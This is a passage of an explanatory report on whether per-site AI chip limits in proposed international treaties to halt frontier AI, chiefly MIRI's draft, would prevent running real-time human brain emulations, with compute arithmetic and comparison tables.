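# Limits on AI chips per site and the computing needs of large brain simulations

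## The question and the argument behind it

A limit on AI chips per site caps the number of specialised processors that may be kept in one place, or networked together, without inspection. Such limits appear in some proposals for an international halt to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which developers train on thousands of these processors at once. Large brain simulations compute the electrical activity of millions or billions of nerve cells. They also need a lot of hardware, and the largest so far have used entire supercomputers.

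Some people who want a halt also hope that computer copies of human minds could do the work that must be done before the halt ends. If running such a copy takes as many chips as training a frontier model, a treaty that prevents the training may also prevent people from running the copy.

### Emulated minds as a way out of a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worried about smarter-than-human AI since the early 2000s. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit the largest training runs, restrict research into better training methods, and confine any group of chips with more capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip, to monitored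 facilities. The halt could last decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, its purpose is to gain time, partly for research into how to design superhuman minds safely.

Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the halt open to debate, but they suggest a few. One is a mature field of alignment research, the study of how to make an AI's goals match human ones, with years of solved problems behind it. Others are a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an AI project under global monitoring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier research agenda from MIRI, sets a broader condition, which is justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) observes that researchers have paid little attention to how such an agreement would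 end. He recommends that it run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Neither the conditions he surveys nor those that Scher and colleagues suggest include brain emulation.

The idea of emulation as an exit comes from other people at MIRI. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* credits Nate Soares with proposing that researchers stop trying to design a general AI from scratch and instead pursue human whole-brain emulation or cognitive enhancement. It adds that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky want enhanced humans, such as people "uploaded" into computers, to work out alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, likewise counts a global pause and enhanced human labour among milestones on the way to safe AI.

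Soares's proposal responds to the worry that regulators may find it hard to judge when AI research has become safe enough to resume. According to MIRI, emulation is far less risky and has clearer criteria for success. Supporters also hope that a copied human would start out with human values, whereas designers would have to instil them in an AI.

Not everyone at MIRI shares this hope to the same degree, and readers who commented on MIRI's post raised several objections. One wrote that brain scanning is nowhere near fine enough, so uploading is decades away and will come too late to compete with superintelligence. Another argued that an emulation with thousands of years of experience and a series of upgrades would itself be a dangerous superintelligence. A third objected that whoever owns the server would hold absolute power over the person running on it. The timing objection is much weaker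 under a halt, because uploading would no longer have to compete with superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes an estimate of about a 50 percent chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064 to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and a halt measured in decades could last that long. The other two objections would still apply under a halt, but they concern whether emulation is wise, not whether the chips would be available.

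Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a scenario in which AI systems cause a string of disasters in the late 2030s and governments ban any system more advanced than the leading model of 2030. By 2080 emulation has become the favoured route to general AI, and it is legal because the research involves no model that exceeds the ban's benchmarks. Bradley and Saad use the scenario to ask how people would treat an emulated mind, so they have no reason to discuss hardware at length. Their ban restricts models, but the MIRI draft also restricts chips, so it could limit the hardware available to an emulation that passes every test written for AI models.

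Speed also matters to this hope. In an interview quoted by All Israel News, Yudkowsky describes enhanced humans who build a "super engineer", perhaps use it to upload themselves, and then work for another thousand years while one to three days pass outside. That would mean running about 120,000 to 365,000 times faster than real time (own arithmetic: 1,000 years is about 365,000 days, divided by three or one). Emulating a brain at its ordinary speed would take far less computing power.

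### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond, which travels down the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it acts on other neurons. Each spike arrives after a short delay, and the strength of the synapse determines how much the spike changes the receiving cell's voltage.

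Synapses far outnumber neurons. Bradley and Saad cite a reconstruction of a fruit fly's central brain with about 25,000 neurons and 20 million connections, or about 800 per neuron (own arithmetic). The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and each neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, typically has thousands of synapses.

A simulation advances in small time steps. At each step, the computer updates every neuron's voltage and records which neurons have fired. It then delivers their spikes across the synapses, sending them between chips when the sending and receiving neurons are on different ones. Each delivery across a synapse is one *synaptic event*. The amount of computation per step depends heavily on the type of model neuron. A *point neuron* has no spatial extent and needs only a few equations. A *compartmental neuron* consists of many connected segments, each with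 its own voltage and ion currents, and requires correspondingly more computation.

Modellers measure speed by the *real-time factor*, the time a simulation takes to run divided by the biological time it covers. At a factor of 1, the simulation runs as fast as a living brain, and at higher factors it runs slower. One simulation of a human-scale cerebellum, which Bradley and Saad also cite, ran at a factor of about 600, a speed at which an emulated person would take about 600 years to do a year's thinking.

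### Chips, memory and the links between them

An accelerator is a chip built to do many arithmetic operations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Engineers developed them to draw images, and AI developers and computational scientists now use them too. The H100 is one such GPU, and MIRI estimates that it has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

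Manufacturers place high-speed memory in the same package as the processor because a fast chip is of little use if its data arrive late. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory. A brain simulation has to store the strength and destination of each synapse. If these data do not fit in one chip's memory, the modeller must spread the network over more chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic.

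The interconnect is the wiring that joins chips to each other. Links between chips inside one server carry far more data per second than links between servers, and links between distant buildings carry even less and add delay. Two groups of chips with equal arithmetic power can therefore differ greatly in what they can do as a single machine.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP on its own means a total, such as the number of operations used to train a model. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a machine performs each second, and relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. Writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for both, which causes much confusion in this field, so the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends writing "FLOP" and "FLOP/s" instead.

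The MIRI draft limits the total computation used in training, by banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rate of computation, by limiting chips. The chip limit does not forbid any total, but it makes large totals slow to reach. Scher and colleagues intend it to work this way, so that an illegal training run on unmonitored chips should take too long to be worth attempting. One H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, would need about 32 years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations (own arithmetic: 10²⁴ ÷ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ per second ≈ 10⁹ seconds).

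Training an AI model takes a certain total amount of computation, so a developer with too few chips can, in principle, train for longer and get the same model. A real-time brain emulation, however, must simulate each second of brain activity within one second, and a machine too slow for that falls further behind the longer it runs.

### Simulation and emulation

A brain simulation computes the activity of model neurons, whose connections may or may not match those of a real animal. In most large simulations, modellers generate the connections at random from statistics, such as how often one type of cell contacts another. A *cortical-scale simulation* has numbers of neurons and synapses approaching those of a mammal's whole cortex. It can produce realistic rhythms of firing without containing any individual's memories or skills.

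An *emulation* starts from one particular brain and is faithful enough to reproduce its behaviour. Bradley and Saad describe whole-brain emulations as systems that mirror the brain's causal structure "to a selected level of detail". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) divides the task into three steps. Researchers scan the brain, translate the scan into a working model by deciding what each structure does and how strongly, and run the model on a computer. The first two steps can also use AI chips, because researchers already use AI to clean up scan data and reconstruct wiring from images, as Bradley and Saad note. That work has no fixed pace, but a real-time emulation has to keep up with a living brain. The argument below concerns the chips needed to run the emulation.

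A brain simulation can be very large without being accurate. The cerebellum simulation that ran 600 times slower than real time had about 68 billion neurons. The nematode worm has 302, and Bradley and Saad report that after years of failed attempts researchers have only recently begun to simulate its nervous system, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviour. The difficulty lies in the scan and the translation, in finding out what the worm's neurons do. With so few neurons, a shortage of processors can hardly be the obstacle.

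Cortical-scale simulations can still help us estimate the hardware an emulation would need, because delivering a spike across a synapse takes about the same amount of computation whether the strength of that synapse came from a person's brain or from a random-number generator. The estimate could be wrong if an emulation needs a different level of detail. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that nobody knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is enough to explain how the human brain works. If it is not, an emulation would have to compute much that today's largest simulations leave out. Alternatively, a coarser model than those now in use might reproduce behaviour well enough.

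### The argument in four premises

Here, "chips" means H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as several.

1. *To stop frontier training, the limit on a site must lie below some number of chips, N.* This would be false if a treaty could stop frontier training at large sites by other means, for instance by inspecting what the chips compute.
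2. *A real-time emulation of a human brain needs more than N chips.* This would be false if a model that runs in real time on N chips or fewer were still faithful enough to reproduce a person's behaviour.
3. *Those chips must work as one cluster at one site.* This would be false if engineers could divide the emulation among several sites, each under the limit, and still exchange spikes quickly enough to keep real time.
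4. *The limit applies to a site that runs an emulation.* This would be false if the treaty exempted such sites, or allowed them to exceed the limit under inspection.

Therefore the limit rules out real-time emulation.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. If L is the limit and E is the number of chips the emulation needs, the first premise gives L < N and the second gives N < E, so E exceeds L. The third premise implies that all E chips are at a single site, and the fourth implies that the site cannot legally hold them.

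N is roughly the size of the smallest cluster that could finish a frontier training run in a tolerable time. The argument uses N so that its conclusion will hold for every limit strict enough to be effective, not just for the figure in one draft. Rebutting the second premise by showing that an emulation needs less than N would prove only that an effective limit can allow one. Whether a particular treaty does would depend on the limit it sets. If an emulation needed half of N, for example, a treaty that set its limit at a hundredth of N to leave a margin for cheating would still exclude it.

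N and E both change over time. Better training methods reduce the number of chips a frontier run requires, and better simulation software reduces the number a brain model requires, so a fair comparison has to use values of N and E from the same date.

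## What the proposed limits count

The argument depends on a limit, L, that no site running an emulation may exceed, but not all existing proposals set such a limit. Some cap the capacity of the hardware in one place, while others cap the computation used for a single AI system, wherever its chips are. Several let an owner exceed the cap if inspectors can watch.

### Chips, capacity, links and sites

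Inspectors can count chips by opening the racks, but the count becomes a less useful measure over time because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. Drafters therefore tend to count capacity, the number of operations per second that a set of chips could perform at full speed. Capacity doesn't measure the links between machines, so drafters may add a test for those links or assume that an owner could connect any chips in the same building.

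Governments could also count sites. One policy under discussion in the United States would ban new data centres. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, oppose it because it does not address the dangers of AI directly and would still let someone build a dangerous system. They write for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. Their objection seems right about chips, since the owner of an existing building can keep replacing its chips with faster ones. The ban would also have little effect on a brain-simulation laboratory, which could rent time in an existing data centre.

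Other rules cap the total computation that goes into one AI system. For example, a draft treaty for a global compute cap would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. These totals do not translate into a number of chips. The treaty would also require states to report large concentrations of advanced hardware, but it sets no threshold for "large".

### Hard caps and monitoring thresholds

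A *hard cap* is a limit that no site may exceed. A *monitoring threshold* is a size above which a site's owner has duties, such as declaring the site and admitting inspectors. Many countries have a similar rule for cash: travellers may bring in any sum, but must declare it above a certain amount. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that regulators treat a threshold on training computation in this way, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and keep a procedure for updating the number.

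The difference between a hard cap and a monitoring threshold is large for an emulation. If the emulation needs more chips than a hard cap allows, nobody can legally run it at a single site anywhere. If it needs more chips than a monitoring threshold, the threshold itself doesn't prohibit running it, but its owners have to move it to a declared site and satisfy the inspectors there, which may be tedious or impossible.

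### The H100-equivalent

MIRI's draft agreement has the most detailed chip limit. Scher and colleagues released the draft in November 2025 and published a version in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The figures below come from the 2025 text, which sets out the treaty article by article.

The draft fixes the *H100-equivalent* at the 16-bit speed of the chip's server version, 990 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). Since other chips may work best with shorter or longer numbers, the draft also expresses the unit as a *Total Processing Performance*, or TPP:

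TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, hence the factor of 2. An H100 performs 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840 (own arithmetic, which agrees with the draft's figure). A chip that performs twice as many steps per second on numbers half as long has the same TPP. Scher and colleagues specify "non-sparse" performance, which excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros, which let the chip skip part of the work.

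Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of 15,840 TFLOP/s, or a TPP of 253,440. Coincidentally, 15,840 is also the TPP of a single H100. Both figures are 990 TFLOP/s, the speed of one H100, multiplied by 16, which is the number of chips in the first case and the number of bits in the second.

The unit measures only arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues accept that fast memory also matters for training AI, but consider it less important than operations per second. That may well be true of AI, but memory can limit a brain simulation more than arithmetic speed does. NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A laboratory that filled its allowance of 16 chips with H200s would have about 2,260 gigabytes to hold synapses, compared with 1,280 with H100s (own arithmetic), yet the two clusters would count as equal under the treaty.

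Because the unit is fixed, fewer physical chips fit under the limit as chips improve. NVIDIA's B200, the successor to this generation, performs roughly 2,250 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Seven B200s fall just below the limit and eight exceed it (own arithmetic: 7 × 2,250 = 15,750; 8 × 2,250 = 18,000). NVIDIA sells them in servers of eight, so one standard server counts as a cluster that its owner has to declare.

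### When chips become a cluster

A *covered chip cluster*, in the draft's terms, is a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total. Chips belong to the same cluster if any one of three things is true:

- they are physically co-located;
- the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- someone has "networked [them] to perform workloads together".

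Scher and colleagues picked 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so households should never reach it. It is very slow for a data centre, where a single network adapter in an H100 server commonly runs at 400 Gbit/s, 16 times as fast (own arithmetic). An owner cannot get round the threshold by using many slow cables, because the draft adds their speeds together.

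The test for shared workloads sets no minimum connection speed. If two laboratories in different cities each owned 12 H100s and ran one brain model across both sets over an ordinary internet connection, together they would have a covered cluster of 24 chips. Scher and colleagues wanted to make it hard to spread a training run over many small sets of chips, but the wording applies equally to an emulation. On paper, this rules out the workaround that the third premise leaves open, even if engineers can make it work, because the limit counts chips that share a workload over a network as well as chips in one building.

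The draft's definition of co-location may cover more chips than the drafters intended. It gives no distance, but one example is three eight-chip H100 servers "residing in the same building", which suggests that servers in the same building count as co-located even if they don't share a network. Read literally, that would count the chips of two unrelated tenants in an office block together. An annex with a stricter definition could settle such cases, and the draft already calls for an annex to define AI chips more precisely.

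A smaller inconsistency affects sets of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, such as two eight-chip H100 servers, which are an ordinary purchase. The definition covers only sets *greater than* 16, so it should exclude this pair, but the clause that lets small sets stay where they are describes them as having *less than* 16. The definition presumably prevails.

Most of the draft's other examples are machines built for AI: an NVIDIA rack of 72 chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and a group of 32 of Google's own AI chips. The last example is "every supercomputer". Some supercomputers, such as Fugaku in Japan, contain no accelerators and run on general-purpose processors. Scher and colleagues include such machines because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. If an owner could configure the chips to train or run AI, and their capacity is above the threshold, the agreement requires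 monitoring. A neuroscientist therefore could not avoid monitoring by choosing processors that no AI company would buy.

The draft treats AI chips as a subset of chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. This would exclude the 45-nanometre processors in the K computer, a supercomputer that ran some of the largest brain simulations of the 2010s. K has been out of service since 2019, so its exclusion has no practical effect, but it shows that "every supercomputer" is a loose description of what the definition covers.

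### Larger clusters stay legal in declared facilities

Article V of the draft sets no maximum size for covered clusters. It requires each government to ensure that those in its territory are in *declared facilities*, which are sites it has reported to the treaty's technical body and opened to monitoring. As one test of access, the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours.

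Existing data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually become declared facilities without moving or changing owners. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of secure sites, but their owners would keep the chips and could use them remotely. For example, a neuroscience institute with 64 H100s in its basement would have to move them to a secure site but would still own them. The draft's separate rules on chip use would determine what the institute could compute on them.

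The treaty would tend to increase the size of declared data centres rather than cap it, because governments must consolidate their chips into even fewer facilities if the technical body asks. Scher and colleagues want concentration because a few large sites are easier to watch, and easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. They compare the system with nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities.

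Scher and colleagues would prefer not to depend on moving hardware. The security features on today's chips are too weak for inspectors to trust from a distance, so inspectors have to know where the chips are and be able to visit them. They cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that developing better on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years. Inspectors might then be able to monitor chips without gathering them together, which would remove much of the reason for a limit per site.

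Governments have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find all covered clusters, move them and submit a register, which they must then update at least every 90 days. The register lists the type, number and location of the chips, serial numbers where available, and how the chips connect. Any transfer needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction. Governments may not break up a cluster to bring its parts under the limit, for example by dividing 24 chips between two sites.

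The draft's appendix on finding chips sets a slower timetable than the 120-day deadline. Inspectors would begin with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year, so the deadline looks unrealistic for this group, which would include many university machines. Scher and colleagues are less worried about small clusters because most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large facilities.

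Article VI of the draft would let the executive council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, allowing for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft doesn't specify a number. A production limit would not forbid any site from growing, but a project that needed a very large number of chips would have to compete for them with everyone else.

### Why sixteen

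Scher and colleagues chose 16 as a compromise. They estimate that 16 undeclared H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's prohibited level of training, which they consider somewhat impractical. They also think the training such a cluster could complete in a realistic time probably poses little risk, as long as research into better methods has stopped too.

The limit was also meant to keep ordinary people from breaking the law by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. At MIRI's rate of three to ten consumer PCs per H100, a hobbyist would need something like 48 to 160 PCs to reach the limit (this report's arithmetic). A large gaming café might have that many, but a person with a few old consoles would not reach the limit.

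The limit is also higher because small clusters are hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 16 of them draw roughly 11 kilowatts (own arithmetic), about as much as a home charger for an electric car and too little for a satellite to pick out. For clusters of this size, the draft relies mainly on compulsory reporting, offers to buy or house people's chips, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing even a limit of 16 is "likely to be challenging", and they chose it partly because lower limits would be even harder to enforce.

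The proposal nevertheless allows that the threshold may have to come down, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. The head of the technical body could change it immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. At a threshold of 8, the most anyone could keep undeclared would be one eight-chip H100 server or three of the newer B200 chips (own arithmetic: 3 × 2,250 = 6,750 TFLOP/s, against a limit of 7,920).

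None of these reasons concerns scientific computing. A university department is much more likely than a hobbyist to own two or three modern servers, but Scher and colleagues mention such users only as people whose purchases would be easy to trace. This is defensible if, as they believe, moving to a declared facility is a minor inconvenience, since researchers already use distant machines through the cloud. Still, nobody chose 16 with a brain simulation in mind. The limit was based on training figures, so it would be a coincidence if an emulation fit under it or exceeded it a thousandfold.

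### The draft published with the book

The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the same limit as the MIRI draft. It defines an H100-equivalent and a covered chip cluster in the same way, including the 25 Gbit/s figure and the phrase "every supercomputer", and its Article V has the same 120-day deadline. Its commentary gives the same reasons for the limit of 16 and mentions the same possible reduction to 8.

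A footnote describes 16 as twice the limit that the book mentions as clearly safe, which puts the book's figure at 8 (own arithmetic). The footnote adds that 16 is "likely still safe for some time yet". Yudkowsky and Soares were therefore more confident about the lower figure, which appears in both drafts.

The two drafts also differ on who could change the limit. In the If Anyone Builds It version, a new International Superintelligence Agency has a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. If the council cannot agree within 24 hours on whether to keep an urgent change, a simple majority decides. In the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block such a change. It might therefore be easier under the book's draft to tighten the limit from 16 to 8, or to relax it for a worthy project.

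### Limits a thousand times higher

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* is a chapter of an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute. It proposes two hard caps. One limits the total computation behind any output of an AI model, including the model's training, and starts at 10²⁷ FLOP. The other limits how fast an AI system runs and starts at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In the essay's *Appendixes*, Aguirre classes any model above either figure as prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap.

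For a system that runs steadily, he equates this speed with the total speed of its cluster. The cap would then allow about 101,000 H100-equivalents to run one AI system (own arithmetic: 10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴)), more than 6,000 times the MIRI figure. Because the cap would apply to each system rather than to the whole site, the owner of a data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents could comply by running several separate systems.

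Aguirre also proposes monitoring thresholds. Developers would report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A cluster with fast links, capable of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,010 H100-equivalents, own arithmetic), would regularly need permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. This system would use security features built into the chips, so nobody would have to move the hardware.

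The same features could produce something much closer to a hard cap on cluster size. Keep the Future Human describes chips that can connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap the number that can work together. Aguirre doesn't propose a number. If a government set one, an emulation that needed more chips than the list allowed could not run at all, regardless of an inspector's judgment. Aguirre also points out that as hardware gets faster, a limit set at a fixed number of operations per second covers smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually single GPUs. The MIRI limit has the same drawback.

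The figure of 10²⁰ operations per second appeared earlier in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which required companies to report computing clusters with that theoretical capacity but did not restrict them. The order covered only clusters whose machines were in one data centre and joined by links faster than 100 Gbit/s, whereas in the MIRI draft either a shared building or a fast link is enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

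All these conversions assume 16-bit operations, as the MIRI unit does. Neither Aguirre's caps nor the order specifies a bit length. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so if 8-bit operations counted in full, 10²⁰ per second would correspond to about 50,000 H100s (own arithmetic). The choice of bit length could therefore change the conversions by a factor of two, which is much less than the difference between 16 and 100,000 H100s.

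*A Narrow Path*, a plan associated with ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years through new national institutions and then an international oversight system. It would require licences for models above a certain size and forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems. Its executive summary contains no limit on chips. One reader objected that regulating large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues combine their chip limit with restrictions on research for the same reason.

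None of the numerical limits here caps what one site may hold under inspection. In the MIRI draft, the limit of 16 is a hard cap for a laboratory that wants to stay undeclared and a monitoring threshold for everyone else. The argument's L can therefore be 16 only for undeclared chips. For a declared facility, the fourth premise holds only if the inspectors refuse to allow the work or a stricter treaty adopts a cap that these drafts leave out.

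The table converts rates at 990 TFLOP/s per H100-equivalent (own arithmetic, rounded).

| Proposal | Quantity limited | Number | H100-equivalents | Hard cap or monitoring threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Capacity of co-located or networked chips | 15,840 TFLOP/s (253,440 TPP) | 16 | Monitoring threshold; hard cap outside declared facilities |
| If Anyone Builds It | Capacity of co-located or networked chips | 15,840 TFLOP/s (253,440 TPP) | 16 | Monitoring threshold; hard cap outside declared facilities |
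| Keep the Future Human | Capacity of a cluster with fast links | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | Monitoring threshold, with remote permission |
| Keep the Future Human | Speed at which one AI system runs | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | Hard cap |
| Keep the Future Human | Total computation behind an AI model's output | 10²⁷ FLOP | None (a total, not a rate) | Hard cap |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Capacity of a cluster in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | Monitoring threshold (reporting only) |
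| Draft treaty for a global compute cap | Total computation used to develop one AI system | 10²⁴ FLOP | None (a total, not a rate) | Hard cap |

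## How few chips keep frontier training out of reach

Inspectors can stop a forbidden training run at a declared facility, so the first premise matters only for chips that nobody inspects. For those chips, N, the number that the limit must stay below, comes from a single division:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training)

A chip's useful speed is its peak speed multiplied by its *utilisation*, the fraction of the peak that it reaches in a real run. Most of the rest is lost while the chip waits for data from memory or other chips.

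To check their limit of 16 chips, Scher and colleagues assume that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation, a rate they consider realistic but optimistic. An H100 peaks at about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so at 50 percent utilisation it performs about 990 trillion, and 16 of them perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶. They reach 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred times as long, or two years.

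The draft uses both totals as thresholds. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer must submit the training code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could cross the lower threshold in about a week without seeking approval, and Scher and colleagues accept this.

At a utilisation of 35 percent, the run would take nearly three years instead of two (own arithmetic). Training with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers would shorten it. The draft counts every such operation in full towards the training thresholds, but the extra speed does not raise a chip's TPP or use up more of the cluster allowance. If a developer could make 4-bit training work well, seven B200s, which fit just under the limit, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a year (own arithmetic: 7 × 9 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁶ per second).

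### Larger runs and longer deadlines

The same division gives the number of chips needed to meet a deadline. On these assumptions, one H100 performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ useful operations in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 120 of them. The table extends this to larger runs (own arithmetic, rounded).

| Training FLOP | Model of roughly this scale | Time on 16 H100s | H100s for a 100-day run | H100s for a two-year run |
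|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴) | 2 years | 120 | 16 |
| 10²⁵ | Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10²⁵) | 20 years | 1,200 | 160 |
| 10²⁶ | Grok-3 (above 10²⁶) | 200 years | 12,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 1,000 years | 58,000 | 8,000 |

The last row is the largest training run with a widely used public estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was the record in September 2025, and Epoch's summary of its findings still lists it as the largest known run. The real frontier is probably higher now, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a growth rate of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, but developers seldom publish their figures. A forum essay, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a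 model that is "probably Mythos 5", which Anthropic released in 2026. A run of that size would need about 150,000 H100s for 100 days (own arithmetic). Because this is one writer's guess, 5 × 10²⁶ is the safer figure to use.

The largest training run does not always produce the most capable model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not do markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. A treaty meant to prevent models as capable as Grok 4 would therefore need a lower limit than one meant only to prevent runs as large as Grok 4's.

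The formula also leaves out the experiments developers do before a long training run. These take a lot of computing, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates research separately from training. A company at the frontier needs many more chips than the table shows, but someone who copies a published recipe could skip most of the experiments.

The deadline matters as much as the size of the run. Commercial developers have a reason to keep runs short, because a developer who waits for better chips and algorithms can start later and still finish first. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs longer than about nine months uneconomic. The MIRI draft, however, would ban research into better chips and training methods. If the ban worked, a violator would gain nothing by waiting and might well accept a run of two years or more.

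Such a violator would still have to avoid detection for all that time. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a 730-day run unprecedentedly long and says inspectors might discover it, although such small clusters are hard to find. Over a 20-year halt, the same cluster could reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But AI chips usually last only a few years, so its owner would have to keep buying replacements, and each purchase would risk detection.

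### Why the ban lies far below the frontier

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the estimate for Grok 4. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, and MIRI notes that it is slightly smaller than the runs behind two openly released models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Existing laws set higher thresholds, at 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, and attach duties to large models rather than banning them.

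MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, and by then it may be too late. Training computation is a substitute that inspectors can estimate beforehand, but nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence. *Scaling laws* are formulas that predict how a model's errors in predicting text fall as its training computation grows. However, a smaller error doesn't translate directly into an ability such as doing AI research, and the formulas hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed.

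Because there is so little evidence, MIRI argues for caution and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also suspects that today's best models are close to some dangerous abilities. It worries most about automated AI research, because a ban on research would be much harder to verify if many people had software that could do the research.

MIRI's draft restricts frontier training as a way to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems. MIRI hopes that the danger begins somewhere above today's best models, but it can't tell how far above, so it sets the ban well below those models. Someone with a different concern, such as job losses, might instead want a threshold that prevents any improvement on existing models.

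The delay before a treaty takes effect is another reason to start with a low limit. MIRI imagines a delay of one to two years, during which training methods would keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of the treaty would achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today (own arithmetic). That is about the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, so the apparent margin below these models would be gone by the time the treaty took effect.

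MIRI describes its two thresholds as gambles. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins. Nobody checks runs below 10²² FLOP for forbidden methods, so the second gamble is that 10²² FLOP would not be enough even with algorithms developed illegally after the treaty begins.

The limit of 16 is weaker against people who start from an existing model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The draft allows people to keep using these models but bans training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that figure in 73 days. For it to take two years, the limit would have to be between one and two H100s (own arithmetic).

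### Better algorithms shrink the safe cluster

*Algorithmic progress* usually means reductions in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, from better data as well as better algorithms. Because of this progress, a cluster too small for a dangerous run today may be large enough in a few years.

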